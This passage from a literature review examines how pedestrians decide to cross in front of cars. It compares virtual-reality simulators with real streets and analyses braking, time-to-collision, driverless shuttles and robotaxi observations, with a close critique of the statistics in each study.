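If there is no real difference and the tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which gives one combined p-value. For gentle braking without the display, the four p-values are about 0.002, 0.041, 0.006 and 0.323, so X is 31.3 and the combined p-value is about 0.0001. The researchers report each result as a certainty, which is 100% minus the p-value.

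| Condition | Shorter distance | Later start | Feels less safe | Braking seems more aggressive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, no display | 99.8% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 99.9% |
| Aggressive, no display | 99.3% | 88.4% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Gentle, display | 88.0% | 67.5% | 55.6% | 58.3% | 72.5% |
| Aggressive, display | 77.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% | 30.1% | 26.4% |

At the usual 95% level, people felt significantly less safe in virtual reality than in the street only when the car braked gently without the display. Martín Serrano and colleagues also report this for aggressive braking, but their figure of 92.2% is below that level.

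A combined percentage of 72.5% is not the probability that a behavioural gap exists, and it does not measure the gap's size. The same difference in metres would produce a higher percentage with 100 participants than with 18, so the percentages cannot show which of two simulators is more realistic unless the experiments are otherwise alike.

Fisher's method also requires independent tests, but these four come from the same crossings. Someone who starts later in front of the same braking car almost always has a shorter distance too, so the method partly counts one difference twice. Multiplying the smallest p-value in each condition by four is safer because it works even for related tests. Without the display, this gives 0.008 for gentle braking and 0.028 for aggressive braking. Allowing for a difference in either direction doubles these to 0.016 and 0.056. The evidence for a behavioural gap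 is therefore fairly strong for gentle braking and borderline for aggressive braking.

The small sample matters more for the results with the display. Even when each person serves as their own comparison, a study of 18 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment could have missed a moderate difference in behaviour, so it does not show that a display makes virtual crossings realistic.

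Martín Serrano and colleagues put the four braking conditions in random order, but they do not report whether participants crossed first in the street or in virtual reality. If the street came first, participants already knew that the car would yield, which should have made them bolder in virtual reality and reduced the measured difference in behaviour between the two settings. If virtual reality came first, unfamiliarity would have added to their caution there, and practice would have helped them in the later street runs.

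### Other direct comparisons

Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, compared a test track near Munich with two simulators near Paris, a headset and a projection room. The track was a single lane in a car park, closed to other traffic. In each setting, a separate group of 30 people aged 20 to 35 watched two cars pass at 30 or 50 km/h with 1 to 5 s between them. Participants stepped forward when they would have started to cross, but did not cross.

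| Result | Test track | Projection room | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Later start than on the track, 3 s gap | – | 0.4 to 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Accepted gaps too short for a safe crossing | 3.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% |

People on the track usually stepped forward before the first car had completely passed, while those in the simulators tended to wait until it had. In the projection room, people accepted almost as many gaps as on the track but started later, so the share of their crossings that would have ended in a collision at normal walking speed was about three times as large. People wearing the headset refused more of the short gaps and were less certain about gaps of 4 s, which people on the track mostly accepted.

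For a given time gap, people in both simulators were significantly more likely to accept the gap when the car was faster, but the effect on the track was not significant. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people in simulators are more sensitive to speed, which their data suggest but do not prove. The estimated effect, in log odds, was about 3.0 in each simulator and 2.0 on the track. The 95% confidence interval on the track ran from −0.4 to 4.6, so the true effect there could be zero or larger than in the simulators. The groups also came from different countries, although the researchers doubt that this explains the results.

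A study that tested the same people in both settings supports their conclusion. In *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, Feldstein and Dyszak (2020) had 30 people watch an approaching vehicle and step back when they no longer considered it safe to cross. When the vehicle was real, the decision depended on the time to collision (TTC), but when it was virtual, the decision seemed to depend on the distance gap, whatever the speed. Schneider and colleagues report that people stepped back at an average TTC of about 2.8 s in the real setting and 2.0 s in the headset. At 30 km/h, that is a difference of nearly 7 m. The order of the settings made no difference.

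*External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles* (Barendse, 2019), a study in Delft, added a third setting. The 28 participants stood beside a two-lane road closed to other traffic, and later saw the same road in a 360° video and in an animated virtual environment. A human drove the real car towards them at 30 km/h and either stopped or drove past. Participants held down a button while they felt safe to cross. The table gives the averages for a car that drove past without showing a message.

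| Result | Street | 360° video | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance when people first released the button | 49.3 m | 42.2 m | 35.5 m |
| TTC at that moment | 6.8 s | 5.4 s | 4.3 s |
| Share of the last 75 m that felt safe | 45% | 47% | 53% |
| Presses and releases over the last 75 m | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The first two rows suggest a large behavioural gap, and the setting significantly affected both measures across all the trials in which the car drove past. But people in the street also changed their minds more often. Someone who releases the button at 50 m, presses it again and finally releases it at 35 m counts as having decided at 50 m. The third row includes such changes of mind, and the setting had no significant effect on that measure (p = 0.085).

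The order of the settings weakens this comparison too. Everyone did the button task in the street first and in the two virtual settings at least a week later. Participants may have let the virtual car come closer because they had grown used to the task.

The car in Delft also had a screen that could show messages. When the car yielded, "WALK" raised the share of the approach that felt safe from 50% to 65% in the street, from 53% to 68% in the video and from 49% to 58% in the animation. The effect of the messages was smaller in the animation, though it did not differ significantly between the settings. This conflicts with the suggestion from Alcalá that people rely more on displays in virtual reality. Barendse notes that the headsets made the screen harder to see, while the Alcalá strip may have been easier to see in virtual reality. How much people rely on a virtual display may depend mostly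 on how well the equipment shows it.

### More cautious or slower to act

The studies disagree about whether virtual reality makes people more cautious.

| Comparison | What people did | Result in virtual reality | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martín Serrano and colleagues, no display | Walked across | Crossed with the car closer, after it had slowed more | More cautious |
| Schneider and colleagues, headset | Stepped forward to cross | Accepted 36.0% of gaps instead of 47.5% | More cautious |
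| Schneider and colleagues, projection room | Stepped forward to cross | Accepted a similar share but started later | Less safe |
| Feldstein and Dyszak | Stepped back when crossing became unsafe | Stepped back at 2.0 s instead of 2.8 s | Less cautious |
| Barendse, animation | Released a button when crossing became unsafe | Released it at 4.3 s instead of 6.8 s | Less cautious |

Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality are reluctant to either accept or refuse a gap. This hesitation would make them look cautious when it delays their crossing, but bold when it delays their judgment that crossing is unsafe. In all five rows of the table, people acted later in virtual reality.

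Hesitation probably explains only part of the difference between virtual and real crossings. People stepped forward 0.4 to 0.5 s later in the simulators than on the track. That delay would account for about half of the 0.8 s difference that Feldstein and Dyszak found, but only a fifth of the 2.5 s difference in Delft, where practice and changes of mind may explain some of the rest.

The type of simulator also affects how people cross. *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, the final report of the project behind the Munich comparison, describes an earlier experiment in which 90 people in three age groups walked across a virtual two-lane road. They accepted more gaps and had more collisions with the headset than in the projection room, the reverse of the later result. The earlier experiment involved walking, faster cars and 12-year-olds, whose results differed most between the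 two simulators. Researchers therefore cannot correct for a headset by subtracting a fixed effect on caution.

### Possible explanations

Maruhn (2022) points out in *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators* that virtual environments often make distances look shorter than they are. This should deter people who judge by distance, because the car seems closer. But if the whole virtual world looks smaller, the car's speed also seems lower by the same factor, so its TTC does not change. Compressed distances would also make people step back sooner, but Feldstein and Dyszak found that they stepped back later.

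The Delft participants also estimated the distance to a parked car, and distances did not look consistently shorter in the animation. For a car at 40 m, the median estimate was 35 m in the street and 40 m in the animation. For a car at 100 m, it was 95 m in both. The estimates varied much more in the animation, with a standard deviation of 32 m instead of 19 m for the car at 40 m. People may therefore judge distance less reliably in a headset without consistently overestimating or underestimating it. Maruhn also found that people judge virtual distances better when they can walk around, which the Delft participants could not do.

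Limited resolution is a more promising explanation for the stronger speed effects. The headset that Barendse used for the animation had 1,080 pixels per eye across a 110° field of view, or roughly ten per degree, while people with normal eyesight can make out details of about a sixtieth of a degree. On this screen, a car 1.95 m wide and 40 m away is about 27 pixels wide, and at 30 km/h its image grows by only about six pixels per second. At 80 m, it grows by less than two. A pedestrian who cannot see this growth clearly must rely mostly on distance, which produces a strong speed effect. This matches the bounded optimal model, in which poorer eyesight alone made simulated pedestrians more willing to cross ahead of faster cars.

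Schneider and colleagues add that low resolution leaves less time to judge fast cars. If people can judge a car only within 100 m, they have 12 s to watch it at 30 km/h but 7.2 s at 50 km/h. Movement may also look less smooth. The Alcalá simulator showed only 15 to 20 images per second, so a car at 30 km/h jumped about half a metre between images.

Sound probably explains less of the difference between virtual reality and the street. Some participants in Alcalá did not hear the virtual engine, and Schneider and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people noticed the sounds of electric vehicles later in virtual reality than in the street. But the 360° video in Delft included sound recorded at the roadside, and people still released the button 7 m later than in the street.

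People do not consistently take more risks in virtual reality, even though no car can hurt them there. The lack of danger could explain the results of Feldstein and Dyszak and of Barendse, but participants in those experiments did not walk in front of the real car either, so the danger differed less than it seems. In Alcalá, where people did cross in front of a real car, they were more cautious in virtual reality. In the Munich comparison, people in the simulators rated their decisions as less safe and a collision as more likely than people on the track did. Most people in the simulators described a possible collision as at least "dangerous".

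Novelty could explain both the hesitation and the long looks at the car in Alcalá, where half the participants had never worn a headset and another third had done so only once. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest that people were curious about the virtual car, and recommend practice crossings with traffic before the real trials. People may also move carefully because they cannot see the walls of the room. Maruhn found that people accepted smaller gaps when the headset showed them a virtual body. The Delft animation did not show one, but the Alcalá simulator did, so a missing body cannot explain the caution in Alcalá.

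Schneider's group later had 13 people stand on the original test track wearing a headset that showed live video of their surroundings with virtual cars added. According to the project's final report, they still accepted fewer gaps than people who faced real cars, even though they could see the real track. The difference therefore probably comes from how the headset shows the cars or how people feel about virtual cars, though 13 people are too few to be sure.

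### Which simulator findings carry over

Simulators reproduce some basic patterns. On the track and in both simulators, people accepted longer gaps more often and started later when cars were faster. In Alcalá, gentle braking increased the crossing distance in both settings. When the car braked gently, the display also increased it. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation for Understanding and Modeling Road User Interaction* reports good relative validity for a simulator in which one person drives and another crosses. Drivers and pedestrians in the simulator communicated nonverbally in similar ways to people in real traffic in the same British city.

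Distances in metres measured in virtual reality do not carry over to the street. In Alcalá, in Delft and in the experiment by Feldstein and Dyszak, people crossed or changed their minds when the car was closer in virtual reality than in the street, by an amount that depended on the task and the display. Maruhn found that none of the simulators he studied, old or new, had absolute validity. A critical gap measured in a headset is therefore a poor basis for programming how close a car may come before it brakes.

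The size of the speed effect is just as doubtful. If people in the street judge mainly by TTC, as Feldstein and Dyszak found, doubling a car's speed at the same TTC may change the odds of crossing far less than it did in the Leeds experiments. The opposite effect, that people cross less often in front of a faster car at the same distance, is better supported because Moore also observed it in real traffic.

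Estimates of how many crossings are unsafe may also be too high. The Leeds experiments with continuous traffic used a projection room, and in the French projection room people started late enough to triple the share of unsafe crossings. The French room did not project onto the floor, so a car disappeared from view when it was directly in front of the participant, which may have made people wait longer. The Leeds room for the braking experiment did project onto the floor, and the delay may be smaller in such rooms.

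Only the Alcalá study compared two braking styles both in the street and in virtual reality, and its harder rate was 1.8 m/s². The hardest braking in the simulator experiments was about three times as strong, and none of these comparisons shows how people in the street would respond to it.

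## Observations of pedestrians on public roads

Pedestrians in ordinary traffic cross to get somewhere, and they risk being hit. Most observations involve cars with human drivers, which provides a baseline for judging how pedestrians behave in front of driverless cars.

### Crossing and waiting in ordinary traffic

In *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) recorded 2,480 pedestrian decisions with a laser scanner and a camera at two zebra crossings without traffic lights in Xi'an, China. Few drivers there stop or slow down voluntarily, although the law requires it.

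| Average | Pedestrian crossed (1,200 cases) | Pedestrian waited (1,280 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Car's distance | 42.5 m | 19.6 m |
| Car's speed | 28.1 km/h | 32.1 km/h |
| Braking the car would need | 0.88 m/s² | 2.91 m/s² |

The last row gives the rate at which the car would have had to brake to stop before the crossing, calculated from its speed and distance, rather than its actual braking. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because pedestrians said in interviews that they consider whether the driver can still stop safely. The rule that people cross if the car would need to brake at less than 1.13 m/s² matched 90.8% of the decisions, compared with 85.7% for a critical gap of 3.72 s.

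The two rules make different predictions about speed. A car at speed v that must brake at exactly 1.13 m/s² to stop in time is v²/2.26 metres away, so its time to collision (TTC) is v/2.26 seconds.

| Car's speed | Smallest distance, braking rule | Smallest TTC, braking rule | Smallest distance, 3.72 s rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 13.7 m | 2.5 s | 20.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 30.7 m | 3.7 s | 31.0 m |
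| 40 km/h | 54.6 m | 4.9 s | 41.3 m |

Under the braking rule, pedestrians need more time in front of a faster car, whereas in the simulator experiments they accepted less. The better fit of the braking rule therefore seems to contradict those experiments, but the evidence is weak. The two rules almost coincide at 30 km/h, close to the average speeds in Xi'an, and Zhang and colleagues set both thresholds using the same decisions they used to compare the rules. They did not test a plain distance rule, although their statistics suggest it might have done well. Whether the pedestrian crossed or waited accounts for about 42% of the variation in distance and 27% of the variation in required braking. Drivers may also have slowed down when they saw someone about to cross, which would link crossing to lower speeds whatever rule pedestrians use.

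In a Boston study, *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019), Terwilliger, Glazer and colleagues searched video from about 200,000 miles of everyday driving for people who crossed in front of the car. They compared the TTC at the moment the pedestrian entered the car's path in 195 crossings. By contrast, people here had less time left when the car was travelling at 20–30 mph (32–48 km/h) than at 10–20 mph, as the simulator experiments would predict. The TTC in neither group differed significantly from the TTC at speeds below 10 mph.

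Terwilliger and colleagues attribute this to misjudged arrival times. In a separate computer task, people overestimated how long a car at 30 mph would take to arrive. Another explanation is that many of the slower cars were yielding. A car that has slowed from 30 to 15 mph for a pedestrian often has a long TTC because it braked, even if the pedestrian would have accepted a shorter one. The videos include only people who crossed, so they cannot show what share of pedestrians accepted a given gap.

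The same study tracked the TTC of 284 cars in the seconds before a pedestrian stepped in front of them. In 34% of cases, the driver had slowed so much that the TTC was rising. More than 34% of drivers may have been slowing, because a driver who brakes evenly to a stop at the pedestrian's line never meets this criterion. The TTC was not rising in about two thirds of the crossings, although Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that pedestrians tend to cross only when the time available to them increases.

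### How hard drivers brake

*How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports human drivers' braking rates, which can be compared with those in the experiments. Ten drivers covered about 980 km on the streets of a Chinese university campus in an instrumented car. They met pedestrians 1,274 times, but most encounters involved groups, junctions or speed bumps. The researchers analysed the 98 encounters with a single pedestrian on a plain stretch of road and clustered them by the car's average deceleration.

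| Driver's response | Share of encounters | Average deceleration | TTC when braking began | Average distance when braking began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 0 | – | – |
| Mild | 8.2% | 0.23–0.62 m/s² | 3.2–6.3 s | 33–36 m |
| Moderate | 36.7% | 0.70–1.48 m/s² | 2.1–5.8 s | 29–33 m |
| Severe | 16.3% | 1.81–3.08 m/s² | 1.7–3.9 s | 17 m |

The ranges in the last column show the averages for pedestrians coming from the left and from the right. All the severe cases involved pedestrians coming from the right, who reach the car's lane sooner because that is the near side of the road in China.

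By this measure, the gentle braking at Alcalá (0.87 m/s²) was moderate, and the aggressive braking (1.74 m/s²) was just below the severe range. The late braking in the Leeds simulator reached 5.72 m/s², almost twice the highest average on the campus. The comparison is rough because an average over a whole encounter does not show the hardest braking. The campus drivers were also travelling fairly slowly, with a safety instructor in the back seat.

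Braking like this is most of what pedestrians have to go on, since drivers hardly ever gesture, as Dey and Terken found.

### Braking as cause and as response

A driver's braking and a pedestrian's decision to step out influence each other, and an observer on a public road cannot separate the two effects. An experimenter can do so by fixing the car's motion in advance, as the researchers at Alcalá did.

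Two of the campus encounters illustrate the problem. In one, a driver travelling at 29 km/h saw a pedestrian 40 m ahead who seemed likely to cross, and braked at an average of 0.28 m/s². The pedestrian looked round, noticed the car and gave way, and the driver accelerated again. In the other, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked vehicle about 20 m ahead. The driver braked at 3.08 m/s², and the pedestrian stopped, saw that the car was yielding and continued crossing.

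The second driver braked hard because the pedestrian was already in the road. Someone who had only the braking rates and the outcomes would see that the pedestrian waited when braking was mild and crossed when it was severe, and might wrongly conclude that hard braking encourages people to cross.

The bias can be large. Suppose pedestrians ignore braking, and every driver brakes if someone steps out and doesn't otherwise. Braking and crossing would then be perfectly correlated, even though braking influenced nobody's decision to cross.

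Checking whether the braking or the crossing came first only partly establishes which caused the other. Terwilliger and colleagues looked at what the car did before the pedestrian entered its path, which rules out braking in response to that step, but drivers also brake in anticipation. Sun and colleagues had their drivers watch videos of the encounters afterwards and use a joystick to indicate, moment by moment, how likely the pedestrian was to cross. In the mild cases, these ratings ranged from 50% to 100%, so drivers were braking even when they were unsure the pedestrian would cross. If a driver slows for someone walking briskly towards the kerb, the braking comes before the crossing but is still caused by the pedestrian's intention to cross. The drivers may have been overconfident in their ratings, because they already knew how each encounter had ended.

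This problem affects the car's speed and distance before any braking less, because the driver has not yet reacted. However, researchers must choose a moment at which to measure them. They can use the moment a pedestrian steps out to cross, but nothing visible shows when a pedestrian decides to wait.

### Cars with sensors on the roof

Companies that develop driverless cars have released recordings from their test vehicles that contain the positions of the car and the people around it. Researchers can use them to analyse encounters on real streets without running an experiment, although in some recordings a person is driving the car.

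Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, used nuScenes, a collection of short scenes from Boston and Singapore. They found 137 adults who had crossed completely in front of the recording car and divided their walks into 1,875 one-second intervals. They used a statistical model to predict whether the person would slow down or speed up in each interval. The study therefore concerns how people adjust their walking once they are crossing, not whether they decide to cross.

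The model correctly predicted 58% of the steps set aside for testing, while always predicting "slowing down" would have been correct for 52%. Part of the difficulty comes from how the researchers defined the two choices. They divided the distance a person walked in one second by the person's current speed, and counted a ratio below 0.99 as slowing down and anything higher as speeding up. A person walking at a steady pace has a ratio of 1 and counts as speeding up, so tiny measurement errors can decide the category.

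Al-Haideri and Farooq left the distance between the pedestrian and the car out of their final model because its estimated effect was not significant and ran in an unexpected direction. This does not show that pedestrians ignore distance, because two variables in the model already depend on it. One is looming relative to the size of the car's image, which is roughly speed divided by distance. The other is a measure of threat that combines the time to collision with the car's direction from the pedestrian. A separate distance term may therefore have had little left to explain.

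The direction and closeness of the threat had the strongest influence. People tended to speed up when the car was close and in front of them, and to slow down when it was close and behind them. Relative speed had a smaller effect. Al-Haideri and Farooq suggest that people perceive risks in front and behind differently. A simpler explanation is that people may hurry until they are out of the car's way and then slow down. A car coming from the side is slightly in front of a pedestrian who has not yet reached its path, and slightly behind one who has passed it. The effects are uncertain, since the model predicts only slightly better than guessing and the published standard errors look far too small for 1,312 training steps.

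Humans were driving the recording cars, although the paper calls them autonomous. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), the company had used these cars for a self-driving taxi trial, but expert drivers controlled them "non-autonomously" while collecting the data. The analysis therefore describes people crossing in front of human-driven cars that carried conspicuous sensors. Some pedestrians may have thought that a computer was driving, as in a Wizard of Oz study, but nobody asked them, and the analysis includes no ordinary cars for comparison. It also provides no evidence about how people respond to the way a computer brakes.

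According to the original paper, *nuScenes* (2019), the team picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 s each by hand, so busy or difficult encounters are probably overrepresented. People who waited for the car to pass are also missing from the 137.

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, compared encounters with a recording car to encounters with other traffic. They used Argoverse 2, a collection of 11-second scenes from six American cities. They selected 411 encounters with recording cars and 2,404 with other vehicles in which, for at least one second, the vehicle and pedestrian were less than 5 s from colliding if both continued as they were. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) lists Argoverse 2 as recorded in autonomous mode, but Pu and colleagues identify the recording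 car by its role and visible sensors, and do not establish whether a person or the automated system was driving in each encounter.

People walked at an average of 1.08 m/s in encounters with recording cars and 1.28 m/s in other encounters. They may have been more careful in front of a car with sensors, or felt less need to hurry because the car gave them more room. The two sets of encounters may also have happened in different kinds of places.

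Pu and colleagues also report that pedestrians reacted faster to the recording cars, mostly within 0.4 to 0.8 s. They took each reaction time to be the delay at which the pedestrian's acceleration best matched an earlier acceleration of the car. This assumes that the pedestrian was reacting to the car. If the driver or the computer was reacting to the pedestrian, the calculated delay is not a reaction time. The statistics are doubtful too. One of the two tests compares the whole distributions, and with 411 reaction times in each group, its published result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, not the reported value below 0.001.

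The paper's most striking claims are that encounters with automated vehicles involve fewer conflicts and more yielding by pedestrians. These are predictions from a model of pedestrians trained on these recordings, so any bias in the data also affects them.

### Driverless shuttles in traffic

Shuttles provide clearer cases because a computer drives them along a fixed route where researchers can set up cameras. But shuttles are usually slow and do not look like cars, so findings from these studies may not apply to a driverless car travelling at 30 or 50 km/h.

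*Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) analysed 22 hours of video from shuttle trials in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The layout of the road strongly affected the paths people took around the shuttles. Researchers who compare shuttles in one street with human drivers in another could therefore mistake an effect of the street for an effect of the vehicle.

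Avignone, Bassani and colleagues avoided this in *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians* by filming both kinds of vehicle at the same crosswalk, which had no traffic lights and was near a hospital in an Italian city. They recorded 24 hours of video over eight days and tracked every vehicle and pedestrian in one lane.

| Result | Shuttle (33 encounters) | Human driver (135 encounters) |
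|---|---|---|
| Vehicle yielded | 100% | 80% |
| Average of the lowest TTC in each encounter | 3.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Pedestrian paused for more than 1 s | 12% | 24% |

None of the shuttle encounters had a time to collision below 1.5 s, the limit Avignone and colleagues set for a serious conflict, while one human driver came within 0.33 s of a collision. They conclude that the shuttles are safer than human drivers and that pedestrians cross more confidently in front of the shuttles.

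The difference in yielding is convincing, although a shuttle that yielded 33 times out of 33 could still fail to yield up to about 9% of the time. The other differences are less certain. The distribution of lowest TTCs did not differ significantly between the two kinds of vehicle, and 12% of 33 encounters is only four people. People may also have paused less because the shuttle always let them go, so the difference in pausing is little evidence of whether they trusted it before it slowed. Avignone and colleagues do not compare approach speeds or braking rates, so their results cannot show whether pedestrians would respond differently to a human-driven vehicle that moved like the shuttle.

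Not all shuttles yield so reliably. In video from five places along a 1.2 km route in Oslo, automated shuttles failed to give way at pedestrian crossings in 26% to 50% of encounters, depending on the place. Another 220 hours of video from Oslo showed frequent hard stops and some road users taking advantage of the shuttles' defensive driving, as Millard-Ball predicted. Driverless vehicles don't all drive the same way, and pedestrians who get used to the shuttle near the Italian hospital would be badly prepared for the ones in Oslo.

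### Robotaxis in service

Robotaxis should offer the best opportunity to study how pedestrians respond to a driverless car's distance, speed and braking, because they drive at ordinary city speeds, often with nobody at the wheel, and meet far more pedestrians than any experiment could. But nobody seems to have published these three quantities for the moment when pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis in service, whether run by Waymo, Zoox, Tesla or the Chinese operators. Public knowledge of these encounters comes largely from journalists and social media videos.

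In the most systematic press test, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, filmed himself checking whether Waymo cars would yield at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. He would take one step off the kerb and wait to see whether the car stopped. Within a week, he recorded more than a dozen that failed to yield. The road has a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h), according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*.

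According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo responded that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, including forward motion, and also consider what nearby vehicles are doing. A person who steps out and then stands still gives an ambiguous sign. Fowler was waiting for evidence that the car would stop, so he gave it no clear evidence that he would cross. He objected that the law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, whatever their software predicts.

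The speed limit makes the disagreement harder to resolve. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 70 m to stop at 1.74 m/s², the rate of the aggressive profile at Alcalá. It would have to start braking when it is still 4.5 s away at that speed, when many pedestrians are still on the pavement. To avoid braking harder, the car has to predict what people will do or slow down for everyone near the kerb.

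Fowler's recordings show that the cars repeatedly failed to yield at one crosswalk. They are not enough to estimate a failure rate for the city, and Waymo may have changed its software since. They also show how the cars responded to one pedestrian who was deliberately testing them, rather than how pedestrians decide whether to cross.

Other reports describe single events. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* recounts how William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo car creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. In the Stanford study with a hidden driver, a car that moved again after stopping made people hesitate, so this behavior would be worth measuring. In September 2026, a video showed a man hiding behind a pole and jumping out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped each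 time, and Carscoops' *PSA* notes that the incident also affected a driver behind it. Such videos show that some people test the cars on purpose, but not how common this is, because people rarely film or share uneventful crossings.

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* describes about 570 hours of public Waymo recordings, made in autonomous mode in six American cities, with positions logged ten times per second. A researcher could use them to calculate the car's distance, speed and braking as each pedestrian enters the lane, but would need to check their accuracy first. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the recordings with independent measurements of self-driving cars in Phoenix and advises against using them to model behaviour without such validation. It examined how the cars start at traffic lights, follow other vehicles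 and change lanes, so their accuracy for pedestrian encounters is still unknown.

Even with better data, cause and effect would be hard to separate, because a robotaxi that looks for signs of intention brakes in response to pedestrians, just as a human driver does. Unlike a roadside observer, however, the robotaxi's operator can check the car's logs to see when the software triggered the braking and what it had detected by then. The operator could also vary the start of braking slightly and at random, within safe limits, and compare how people respond. Braking would then differ between encounters for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian, as it did at Alcalá, but the experiment would involve thousands of people who had not volunteered and could not consent, which would raise an ethical question.
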